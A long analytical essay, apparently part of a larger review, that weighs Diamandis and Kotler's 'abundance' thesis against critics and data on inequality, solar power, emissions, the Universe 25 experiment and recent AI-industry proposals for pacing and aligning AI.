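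A street vendor who earns $5 a day and owns a $100 phone would never have bought a satellite navigation receiver in 1982, when one cost about $120,000 and the few buyers were organizations that could use it profitably. Without her phone, she would ask for directions. If someone offered her $10,000 never to use a smartphone again, she would have good reason to accept, because that is more than five years' income. If she accepted, the phone would be worth less than $10,000 to her, whatever its parts once cost. She also can't spend any of the $7.1 million on rent or food.

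The total is also absurd. Seven billion phones at $7.1 million each come to about $50 quadrillion, roughly fifty times all the personal wealth in the world, judging by the figures in *Global Economic Inequality*, a chapter of the World Inequality Lab's 2026 report.

Still, the phone calculation is a clumsy attempt to capture the real value of free digital services, which income figures miss. For NBER's *Estimating Consumer Welfare Gains from Free Online Services*, Brynjolfsson and his co-authors, several of whom work at Meta, ran experiments with nearly 40,000 people in 13 countries, which included asking how much money they would accept to give up Facebook for a month. They found that ten digital services, including Facebook and YouTube, were worth $2.52 trillion a year to their users, or about 6 percent of the countries' combined GDP. The gains were larger relative to income for poorer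 people and poorer countries.

That is good evidence for part of the abundance thesis, and it comes from asking people what they would give up. It also shows that the $7.1 million figure is far too high. Six percent of the vendor's income is about $110 a year. Even if the true figure for her were five times that, it would take nearly 13,000 years to add up to $7.1 million.

### Who gains and who controls

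The World Inequality Lab estimates that the richest tenth of adults own three-quarters of all wealth and the poorest half own 2 percent. Bloomberg's *World’s Rich Own Triple The Wealth Of Poorest Half, Study Finds* (2025) gives the average holding in the poorest half as €6,500, or about $7,550. Since the 1990s, billionaires' wealth has grown by about 8 percent a year, compared with 3.4 percent for the poorest half.

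Income trends are more hopeful. Since 1980 the average income of the poorest half has grown 1.8 percent a year, faster than the 1.2 percent of the top tenth, though groups at the very top did at least as well as the poorest half. Brookings' *The present and future of global inequality* reports that the poorest half's share of the world's consumer spending rose from 7 percent in 2000 to 12 percent in 2025, while the share of the top 1 percent fell. The rich are therefore not the only ones who have gained since 2012. But growth rates can mislead when starting incomes are so far apart. At those rates, a year's growth adds about $90 to an average income in the poorest half and about $1,900 to one in the top tenth.

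Diamandis and Kotler can reply that their thesis never required equality. Diamandis told the TED audience that abundance is about "a life of possibility," not "a life of luxury for everybody," and that most Americans below the poverty line have refrigerators, air conditioning and cars that the robber barons couldn't have imagined. This reply is sound for basic needs, because it matters much less that some people have yachts if everyone has clean water. It's weaker for the book's more ambitious promise of goods once reserved for the wealthy, because a technology's owner can keep its price high even when it is cheap to make.

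Insulin, for example, has been in use since 1922 and costs a few dollars a vial to produce. Yet Eli Lilly raised the American list price of its Humalog brand from about $21 a vial in 1996 to about $275 two decades later. The company cut the price by 70 percent in 2023, after Congress had capped what Medicare patients pay. Technology had made insulin plentiful long before then, and the change in 2023 was mostly political.

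Kirkus Reviews liked *We Are as Gods* (2026) but found the question of who will control its technologies "conspicuously absent." The opening chapter supports this criticism. It compares modern inventions to Old Testament miracles, and its "judgment miracles" include facial recognition, predictive policing, autonomous weapons and algorithms that help to sentence criminals. The list describes what these systems can do for whoever runs them but doesn't mention the people they are used on, who may have no say in the matter and no way to appeal. A later chapter is called "The Dark Side of Abundance," so Diamandis and Kotler don't think every consequence is good, but unwanted side effects are a separate issue from who controls the technologies.

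### "The Earth is full"

Other critics doubt that the planet can supply so much. The best known, Paul Gilding, a former head of Greenpeace International, spoke just before Diamandis at TED on February 28, 2012.

Gilding (2012), in *The Earth is full*, cited the Global Footprint Network's estimate that the world economy needed 1.5 Earths to sustain it. People could exceed the limit for a while by using up soil, forests and groundwater, but he called governments' plans to quadruple the economy within 40 years impossible. He said growth would stop and a crisis was "now inevitable." He asked the audience to imagine 30 percent unemployment in America and empty supermarket shelves.

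Diamandis then gave his own talk. He put "climate crisis" first in a list of problems, followed by species extinction and shortages of water and energy. According to TED's transcript, he said of such problems that "ultimately we knock them down." *Tech giants get lecture on perils of gadget worship*, a news agency report (Chapman, 2012), quotes him as saying only that "we have the ability" to do so, a much safer claim than the prediction in the transcript. He mainly repeated the book's argument about sunlight and seawater, and he added that the cost of solar power had halved in the previous year.

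Chris Anderson, who ran the conference, asked for a show of hands. Gilding remembered the 1,500 people as "pretty evenly divided," while an attendee writing in *TED 2012* (2012) saw a slight edge for Diamandis. The attendee also noted that Diamandis would probably turn out to be right if people believed Gilding and acted, and that Gilding might be right if people believed Diamandis and relaxed.

The two men disagreed less about technology than the titles of their talks suggest. Gilding had worked out a plan to eliminate net carbon dioxide emissions in 20 years with Jørgen Randers, who co-wrote *The Limits to Growth*, and he told the audience it was "pretty easy and pretty cheap." But he didn't expect anyone to do it until a crisis forced them to.

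RenewEconomy's *Will the techno-optimists save the world?* argues that environmental damage lags behind its causes, so by the time people feel it, more is already unavoidable. The essay describes smartphones, the favorite example at TED, as a "toy technology" that makes life more convenient and threatens no powerful industry. Clean energy threatens oil, coal and car companies, and the oil industry alone was worth $3 trillion a year. Without strong price signals and government support, the essay argues, replacing such industries would take many decades that the world didn't have.

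### Solar power, emissions and growth since 2012

Diamandis was right about the cost of solar power. He cited an MIT forecast that it would fall to six cents a kilowatt-hour in the sunny parts of the United States by 2020, and the US Department of Energy announced in 2017 that large solar plants had reached that cost. Worldwide, the average cost from new large plants fell from about 42 cents in 2010 to 4.3 cents in 2024, according to the International Renewable Energy Agency. It halved roughly every four years, which is remarkable for an energy source but much slower than the doubling every 12 to 24 months that Diamandis expects from anything that becomes an information technology.

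Gilding was right that cheap technology would not be enough to bring emissions down quickly. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and cement rose from about 35 billion tonnes in 2012 to about 38 billion in 2025, and solar power supplied only about 7 percent of the world's electricity in 2024. Carbon dioxide accumulates, and solar panels do not remove the some 500 billion tonnes the world has added since the debate. Current research suggests that warming would roughly stop once net emissions reached zero, which is better than Gilding expected, but temperatures would stay high for centuries and the seas would keep rising.

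Gilding's economic forecast has done badly so far. The world economy has grown every year since the debate except 2020, when the pandemic shrank it, and is now more than 40 percent larger. American unemployment peaked just below 15 percent that spring. He had cited rising commodity prices as evidence that the limits were already causing harm, but oil fell from over $100 a barrel in mid-2014 to under $30 in early 2016. He may yet be right, but because he set no date beyond "soon" and "in our lifetime," nobody can test his forecast until it comes true.

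The Global Footprint Network now puts humanity's footprint at about 1.8 Earths rather than 1.5. But Linus Blomqvist and colleagues showed in 2013 that the whole excess over one Earth came from carbon dioxide, which the method converts into the area of forest that could absorb it. Clean energy could therefore bring the footprint below one Earth without ending growth. For the same reason, the figure is a poor guide to eroding soil and emptying aquifers, which Gilding also worried about.

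Planetary boundaries are limits that scientists have proposed for nine natural systems, beyond which the risk of serious damage rises. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research judged in 2025 that humanity had crossed seven of them, including those for climate, species loss, land use and fertilizer runoff. The limits involve a lot of expert judgment, and crossing one doesn't mean imminent collapse. But solar panels address only some of them, since cheap electricity doesn't prevent farmers from clearing forests.

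The ozone layer is one of the two systems still within bounds, and it is recovering. Its recovery required both the substitutes that chemical companies developed for the gases destroying it and the 1987 agreement among governments to phase those gases out.

Solar power has a similar history. Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik of MIT estimated in 2018 that policies to expand the market, such as Germany's guaranteed prices for solar electricity, accounted for about 60 percent of the fall in the cost of panels between 1980 and 2012. Governments had created customers, which allowed manufacturers to cut costs by building bigger factories and learning from experience. Diamandis's best forecast therefore came true largely because of public policy, although according to Gilding he told the conference that markets rather than governments would drive the solutions. Governments can also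 withdraw their support, as Congress did in July 2025 when it voted to end tax credits for most new wind and solar projects years ahead of schedule.

### Culture and consumption

*Abundance* did mention environmental problems, though some early readers complained that it ignored climate change. Bowers (2014), in *Review of Abundance*, was hostile to the book but credited it with acknowledging "environmental challenges," including a brief remark that the American way of life is degrading nature at an unsustainable rate. He objected that Diamandis and Kotler then said nothing about consuming less. In 2026 they concede that abundant energy has "unleashed an abundance of carbon." Yet the miracles in their new book include carbon capture, which they say "reduces atmospheric CO₂." Atmospheric CO₂ has risen every year, and machines that capture it from the air remove far less than a thousandth of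 annual emissions.

Chet Bowers, who wrote about education and the environment, also thought that "human needs" was a misleading abstraction in a world with almost 6,000 languages. Many communities meet some of their needs through what he called the cultural commons: skills, food growing, healing and mutual help that people pass on face to face and largely without money. These practices use few resources, and he feared that digital technology would replace them with shopping. He called One Laptop per Child a form of "cultural colonization."

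This goes too far for the needs at the bottom of the pyramid, since contaminated water makes people ill whatever language they speak. Bowers also treated an estimate that computers could do 47 percent of American jobs as a forecast that those jobs would disappear within two decades. The country has millions more jobs now than it did then. But he was right to ask what people do when something becomes cheap, and the story Diamandis likes to tell about aluminum suggests an answer. At TED he said that electrolysis had made the metal so cheap that "we use it with throw-away mentality." Aluminum production now causes about 2 percent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions.

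## Kotler's response and the later use of "abundance"

Kotler has conceded more to critics than Diamandis has, although he rarely answers them by name. In 2012, on Jason Hartman's podcast for property investors (*Technological Optimism with Steven Kotler*), he denied that the book was techno-utopian and said the experts who warned of dire challenges were "not wrong." As he stated the thesis, the four forces should give humanity "the power to significantly raise global standards of living" over the next 20 to 30 years. This is easier to defend than the book's promise, because living standards can rise a long way while hundreds of millions of people still lack clean water.

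He also partly answered the question of who controls the technology. He told Hartman that communication technology favors individuals over institutions, which helps the terrorist as well as "the man on the street." He acknowledged that during the Arab Spring, governments had learned to use the protesters' tools to round them up, but he still expected freedom to keep spreading. Freedom House, which rates countries' political rights and civil liberties, recorded a worldwide decline every year from 2006 to 2024.

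Kotler's own reason for writing the book was to save wild species, and his answer on ecological limits came from that goal. He wanted large stretches of wild land to link the national parks, and he hoped to free up that land by growing crops in skyscrapers and meat from stem cells. This plan is more specific than Diamandis's appeal to sunlight and seawater, and it could free a lot of land, since Kotler put cattle range at 30 percent of the world's land. But it relies on vertical farms, which have struggled. Plantagon of Sweden, his example of a company building one, went bankrupt in 2019. Kotler hasn't given up on the idea. Poddtoppen's *AI, Cognitive Overload and Peak Performance with Steven Kotler*, a podcast listing for an interview about the 2026 book, includes cultured meat, vertical farming and rewilding among the topics.

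In Fresh Consulting's *The Future of Human Performance*, another interview about that book, Kotler recalled that *The Wall Street Journal* was "so offended" by *Abundance* that it ran a two-page attack. He didn't say what the newspaper's objections were, and he responded with figures on global progress. Those figures don't address Atkinson's criticism about growth, Ogden's about maintenance or Hafner's about medical evidence, and Kotler mentioned none of the three critics in either interview.

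Nikola Danaylov, a podcaster who interviewed Kotler in 2012 and April 2026, put more specific criticisms to him. In *Steven Kotler on We Are As Gods*, Danaylov (2026) describes challenging the idea of technophilanthropists and asking whether they are visionaries or "new robber barons." He also lists "what Kotler now regrets" about the first book as a topic. He doesn't include those regrets or Kotler's answer about the technophilanthropists in his written account, and he dwells on how much the two agreed.

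Kotler calls himself "the realist" and Diamandis "the hardcore optimist," and says they disagree about population, longevity and AI. According to Robb Report Singapore, Diamandis predicts that AI will solve "almost every problem we have." Kotler uses AI every day but considers it the most overhyped technology since NFTs and Bitcoin, and he warns that the loudest people talking about it are selling it. He also said that language models can't help a scientist at the cutting edge of a field. That is no longer true, since AI systems have now proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

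Diamandis and Kotler also differ on jobs. Altucher (2026), in *Peter Diamandis Warns of the Emotional Pandemic*, reports that Diamandis expects job cuts and unemployment in the near term, along with a "universal high income." Kotler expects slower change. He told Fresh Consulting that AI had eliminated 54,000 jobs in 2025, compared with two million a year lost to ordinary turnover. The actual turnover figure supports his point more strongly, since American employers lay off or dismiss about 1.7 million people *a month*. But the 54,000 is close to a published count of layoffs that employers attributed to AI, and such a count leaves out people whom companies decided not to hire because of AI.

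### The dark side of abundance

*We Are as Gods* argues that material progress is real and causes new problems. Kotler says that cheap food has led to obesity, cheap energy to carbon emissions, convenience to plastic waste, and social media to what he calls the largest mental health crisis in history. In their joint summary, Kotler and Diamandis add polarization and the fear of unemployment. They argue that nobody can solve such problems alone and that without new levels of cooperation, "abundance will collapse under its own weight."

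Some of these links are better supported than others. Burning fossil fuels certainly puts carbon in the air, but whether social media caused a mental health crisis is disputed. In 2023, a committee of the US National Academies concluded that the research did not show that social media had changed adolescent health across the population.

Diamandis and Kotler wrote about the dangers of exponential technologies before 2026. *Abundance* has an appendix on them. *Bold* says less, and The Washington Post's reviewer complained that it presented only the bright side. Most of the appendix concerns misuse, such as a terrorist making a virus, whereas the 2026 argument is about ordinary use. Cheap energy can warm the planet without anyone intending harm, so better policing would not help.

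Kotler's view of cooperation has changed more. In 2012 he told Hartman that humanity seemed to be "evolving towards greater and greater states of cooperation," though he admitted that this was "almost a metaphysical argument." By 2026 he saw cooperation as scarce. The joint summary calls it "unstable" and says that it appeared briefly during the pandemic and then vanished. This is a concession, because the original thesis depended on cooperation growing along with the technology.

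Jonathan Witt, a conservative critic, raised the loss of meaning 14 years before Kotler did, in a review of *Abundance* for the Acton Institute, a think tank that promotes free markets and religious faith. In *Technological innovation can grow the pie, but it can't love you*, Witt praised the book's confidence in entrepreneurs and said it had made him more optimistic about solar power. But he was disturbed by a passage in the health chapter about robots that would care for old people, provide "emotional support" and listen to the same story 25 times. Witt granted that the alternative might be a grim and understaffed nursing home, but he thought that an old woman with a machine for a friend was missing something that the book's idea of abundance left out.

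Dan Barry, the book's source for that passage, expected robots capable of "real, nuanced conversations" within 25 years. Chatbots could hold such conversations in about ten, but robots that can safely help someone in the bathroom are still not common in homes. Kotler now sounds a little like Witt. He told Fresh Consulting that people who spend a morning with a chatbot find it less rewarding to talk to their own children, because a child's replies aren't customized to them. Witt's remedy was family, friends and faith, while Kotler recommends changing how people manage their attention, a skill his company teaches.

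### Universe 25

Kotler's main evidence that abundance itself can be harmful is a mouse experiment. In his telling, the animal behavior researcher John B. Calhoun wondered in 1968 what abundance would do to mammals whose brains had evolved for scarcity. He built a perfect habitat and watched mouse society fall apart. Some males did nothing but groom themselves, others formed violent packs, and mothers neglected their young. Kotler concludes that "we are actually not hardwired for abundance."

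Calhoun published the results in 1973. He put four pairs of mice in a square pen about 2.6 meters across, with nest boxes for 3,840 animals, unlimited food and water, and no predators. The population doubled about every 55 days until it reached 620, then grew more slowly and peaked at about 2,200 on day 560. Soon afterward, no more young survived. Kotler says Calhoun "shut the experiment down early because it got so crazy," but Calhoun was still counting the mice almost four years after the start, when the few survivors were too old to breed.

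Calhoun's explanation also differed from Kotler's. He thought that so many young mice survived, with no way to leave, that the social order had too few places for them. The rejected males withdrew or fought, constantly disturbed mothers abandoned their litters, and the next generation never learned normal behavior. On this account, the trouble came from crowding and confinement, and abundance contributed mainly by letting the population grow.

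The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because Calhoun studied one population in one pen that combined abundant resources, crowding and no exit. To separate the explanations, he would have needed a second pen with as much food but far fewer mice, and a third with an exit. The case for applying the result to humans is weaker still. When the psychologist Jonathan Freedman put volunteers in crowded rooms around 1970, they did no worse on the tasks he gave them. People can also move away, use contraception and invent new roles for themselves.

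Calhoun believed the lesson applied to people. The 2026 book quotes a line of his, which Danaylov paraphrases, that there is no logical reason why a species as complex as man should be safe from a similar sequence. But the absence of a logical reason against something is very weak evidence for it. Low birth rates in rich countries might look like an early stage of Universe 25, but in 2012 Kotler presented falling birth rates as one of the great benefits of clean water and women's rights, with Morocco as his example. Rich countries also generally have less murder than poor ones, which is the opposite of what one would expect if they were following Universe 25, with its roving packs of violent males.

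### Can people learn to cooperate at scale?

Kotler says he wrestled for years with how to get people to cooperate on the scale of the problem, and that the pandemic changed his mind about whether it was possible. He told Fresh Consulting that before Covid, humans had cooperated at scale only in wars and sporting events. Counterexamples include the eradication of smallpox, which the United States and the Soviet Union both supported during the Cold War, and the 1987 agreement to protect the ozone layer.

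His account of the pandemic is partly right. Scientists shared the virus's genome quickly and developed vaccines in record time. But he says they did it at "cut-rate costs," when the US government alone committed more than $10 billion. Governments also decided who got the vaccine, and they cooperated much less well than the scientists did. Rich countries bought most of the early doses, and at the end of 2021, fewer than one person in ten in low-income countries had received any.

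Kotler and Diamandis claim that cooperation at scale has become "a trainable capability." In support, Kotler cites a 2021 study by Mohammad Shehata of Caltech and colleagues, which found a distinctive pattern of brain activity in pairs of people absorbed together in a music video game. He also cites Syneurgy, software that his own chief science officer helped build and that analyzes recordings of video meetings for signs of trust and synchrony.

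The brain study identifies a state that two people can share. It doesn't show that training can help them enter it, or that they would cooperate better afterward on something they disagreed about. Software that scores a team's meetings might help the team, if the scores are accurate, but a team already shares an employer and a goal. To support Kotler's claim, researchers would have to train some negotiating groups and not others, then check whether the trained groups reached better agreements and kept them.

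Large groups in harmony can also make matters worse. Kotler calls this feeling "communitas," and one of his examples is a political rally where the candidate sways the whole crowd. People at a rally may cooperate well with each other while becoming more hostile to the other party, adding to the polarization that the authors themselves list as a problem.

Climate change is hard to address even when governments trust each other, because a country that cuts its emissions pays the whole cost and gets only a small part of the benefit. Well-meaning governments are still tempted to let others go first. The ozone agreement dealt with this by restricting trade in the harmful gases with countries that stayed out. Better relations among the negotiators may have helped, but the trade rule gave reluctant governments a reason to join.

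Kotler founded the Flow Research Collective, which trains people to reach "flow," a state of complete absorption in a task. According to Fresh Consulting, his training has reached people in 156 countries and executive teams at Google, Meta and Microsoft. He says the next ten years belong to "leaders in flow" who can collaborate with each other and with AI. He therefore has a commercial interest in the 2026 book, as Diamandis had in the 2020 health chapter, because readers who accept the book's diagnosis are potential customers for his training.

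Some of his numbers need the same care. He says McKinsey found that top executives are 500 percent more productive in flow. The figure comes from a 2013 article in which Susie Cranston and Scott Keller of McKinsey reported how much more productive executives in workshops said they were at their peak, without any measurement of their output.

Kotler asks prospective clients whether they can pay their bills with a little left over, because somebody who is worried about food or rent has "too much fear" for the training to work. His advice on managing distraction may well help an overloaded executive, but by his own account he can't train people whose basic needs, the subject of the abundance thesis, are unmet. The advice also doesn't address Ogden and Atkinson's questions about who would maintain the pump and pay for the research.

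### Another *Abundance*

In March 2025 the journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson published a bestseller also called *Abundance*. They argue that America has too little housing, clean energy and transport because its rules make building slow and expensive and its governments have lost the ability to carry out big projects. One of their main examples is California's high-speed railway, which has yet to carry a passenger although voters approved money for it in 2008.

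The two books share some goals. Klein and Thompson open with an imagined 2050 of desalinated water, vertical farms and lab-grown meat, much like the future Kotler described in his interview with Hartman. But the books propose nearly opposite ways to get there. Diamandis and Kotler argue that small teams with cheap technology can do what only governments once could. Klein and Thompson think that much of the technology already exists and that the missing part is a government able to permit, fund and build. For example, solar panels at a tenth of their old price don't help a city much if the power line to it spends ten years in review.

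Klein and Thompson's *Abundance* does not seem to draw on the earlier book, despite the shared title. Thompson called for an "abundance agenda" in *The Atlantic* in January 2022, in an essay prompted by the shortage of Covid tests, and he presented it as a response to American scarcity rather than as a version of the 2012 thesis. The later book's argument is closer to the views of some of the first book's admirers. Witt hoped in 2012 that solar companies would escape "suffocating regulation," but he objected just as strongly to government funding, which Klein and Thompson want more of.

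Klein and Thompson make institutions central to their argument, which fills the largest gap in the 2012 one. Zephyr Teachout, a law professor who studies corporate power, raised a familiar objection, that their account gives too little attention to the companies that benefit from scarcity. Insulin is a good example, because zoning was not what kept its American price high.

### What AI companies promise

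The leaders of AI companies use the word "abundance" more as Diamandis does. Sam Altman of OpenAI titled a September 2025 essay "Abundant Intelligence" and proposed a factory that could produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week. That same month, Elon Musk's Tesla published a plan whose goal was "sustainable abundance." Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, credits Diamandis and Kotler's *Abundance* with helping to move the global conversation "from fear to possibility" in an endorsement on Kotler's website.

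Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, is more guarded. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), he repeats his hope that AI will raise the quality of life for everyone, but adds that it is "deeply unclear" whether social and political systems are mature enough for the power AI brings. *We Are as Gods* makes a similar argument.

AI also changes the role of the poor in the thesis. In 2012 Kotler was most excited about the rising billion as "producers," but the universal high income that Diamandis and Musk have both promised would make them recipients. This version of the thesis relies on governments more than any other, because somebody would have to collect the money from the owners of the machines and distribute it, across borders if it is to reach the people *Abundance* was written about.

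Adam Becker, a science journalist with a doctorate in astrophysics, rejects the whole genre. In his 2025 book *More Everything Forever*, he attacks the futures that Musk, Altman, Jeff Bezos and others describe, including godlike AI, digital immortality and space colonies. In an interview summarized in *Adam Becker on More Everything Forever and Big Tech's Future Myths* (Socrates, 2025), he said that Silicon Valley had "confused science fiction with science" and was working on imaginary problems "while the world burns."

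Becker's dismissal of powerful AI looks much weaker at the end of 2026 than it did when his book came out, but his point about priorities doesn't depend on that dismissal. An AI that can prove a famous theorem may still do nothing for a village without a clinic if the AI's owners have no reason to use it there. However, his criticism fits Mars colonies better than it fits *Abundance*, whose first goals, water, food and shelter, address real problems.

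### Diamandis in November 2026

Diamandis's position has also changed. Nusca (2018), in *XPRIZE Founder Peter Diamandis*, quoted him as saying that individual entrepreneurs were now "more powerful than governments." In *Alignment, Containment, and Fear*, an essay published on November 30, 2026, Diamandis (2026) named governments, alongside the leading AI companies, among those who must act within the next 18 months. He was responding to a conversation between Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who doubts that people can keep control of machines far more intelligent than they are. Diamandis answers "Maybe," and says the goal should be alignment, meaning AI that wants what is good for people. He borrows Geoffrey Hinton's comparison with a mother, who is far more capable than her baby and wants the best for it.

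He announces ten steps in his summary but eight in the heading above them. In the first, AI companies would publish the goal they give their systems. He thinks this goal should be to provide every person with food, water, energy, healthcare and education, which would turn the abundance thesis into an instruction for AI. The list is shorter than the 2012 pyramid and omits freedom, which was at the top. He writes that "humanity" must set the goals but doesn't explain how eight billion people would agree on them.

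His second step is to "pace the frontier." According to Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, the phrase comes from a September essay by Amodei, which Altman and Musk quickly endorsed and the White House resisted. Diamandis favors two methods. The first, proposed by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is for every company to report how well its models predict text and for all of them to stop at agreed limits until they can monitor the models better. The second, proposed by Musk, is for rival companies to test each other's models before release.

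Both ideas are more practical than training people in group flow, because they give companies something to measure and someone to check it. But a limit on text prediction would miss abilities that a model gains in later training, and a company asked to test a rival's product has a motive to delay it. Neither method includes a penalty for a company that ignores the limit, so a government would have to impose one. Companies do the work in his first three steps.

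The third step is for companies to publish how much of their computing power they use for alignment. Diamandis cites OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20 percent as a precedent. He doesn't mention that OpenAI broke up the team that was promised this share in May 2024, or that *Fortune* reported soon afterward that the team had never received it. The episode supports his proposal to publish the figures, but it also gives reason to doubt any measure that depends on trusting companies.

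He opens his list of dangers and safeguards with the idea that fear is a bias. He writes that people pay "10 times more attention" to negative news than to positive news, but gives no source. The Upworthy experiments that Kotler often cites found a far smaller effect. He also says that stress hormones weaken the part of the brain that plans, so fear is "a terrible place to face the future from," and that AI's leaders must "quell the pandemic of fear."

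He used the same phrase about Covid. In an interview with The Atlas Society two years into the pandemic, he said it had been "a pandemic of fear" as well as a viral one. He was right that people panicked, but the virus killed millions, and fear led many people to take sensible precautions. Fear of AI may likewise be excessive or too mild, and we can't tell which from brain chemistry. The AI safety ratings he quotes in his own essay give some reason for concern, since the best company gets a C+ and two get an F.

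Three months earlier, Diamandis had been more willing to take the public's side. In *Tech's Trust Problem Is a Product Problem*, Diamandis (2026) wrote of Americans' distrust of the technology industry that "the public is not wrong." He had asked his followers on X how companies could win back trust, and he endorsed the most popular reply. In it, a man named Farzad said companies should "prove out the abundance thesis" in health, housing, education and the cost of living, with results people can see in their daily lives.
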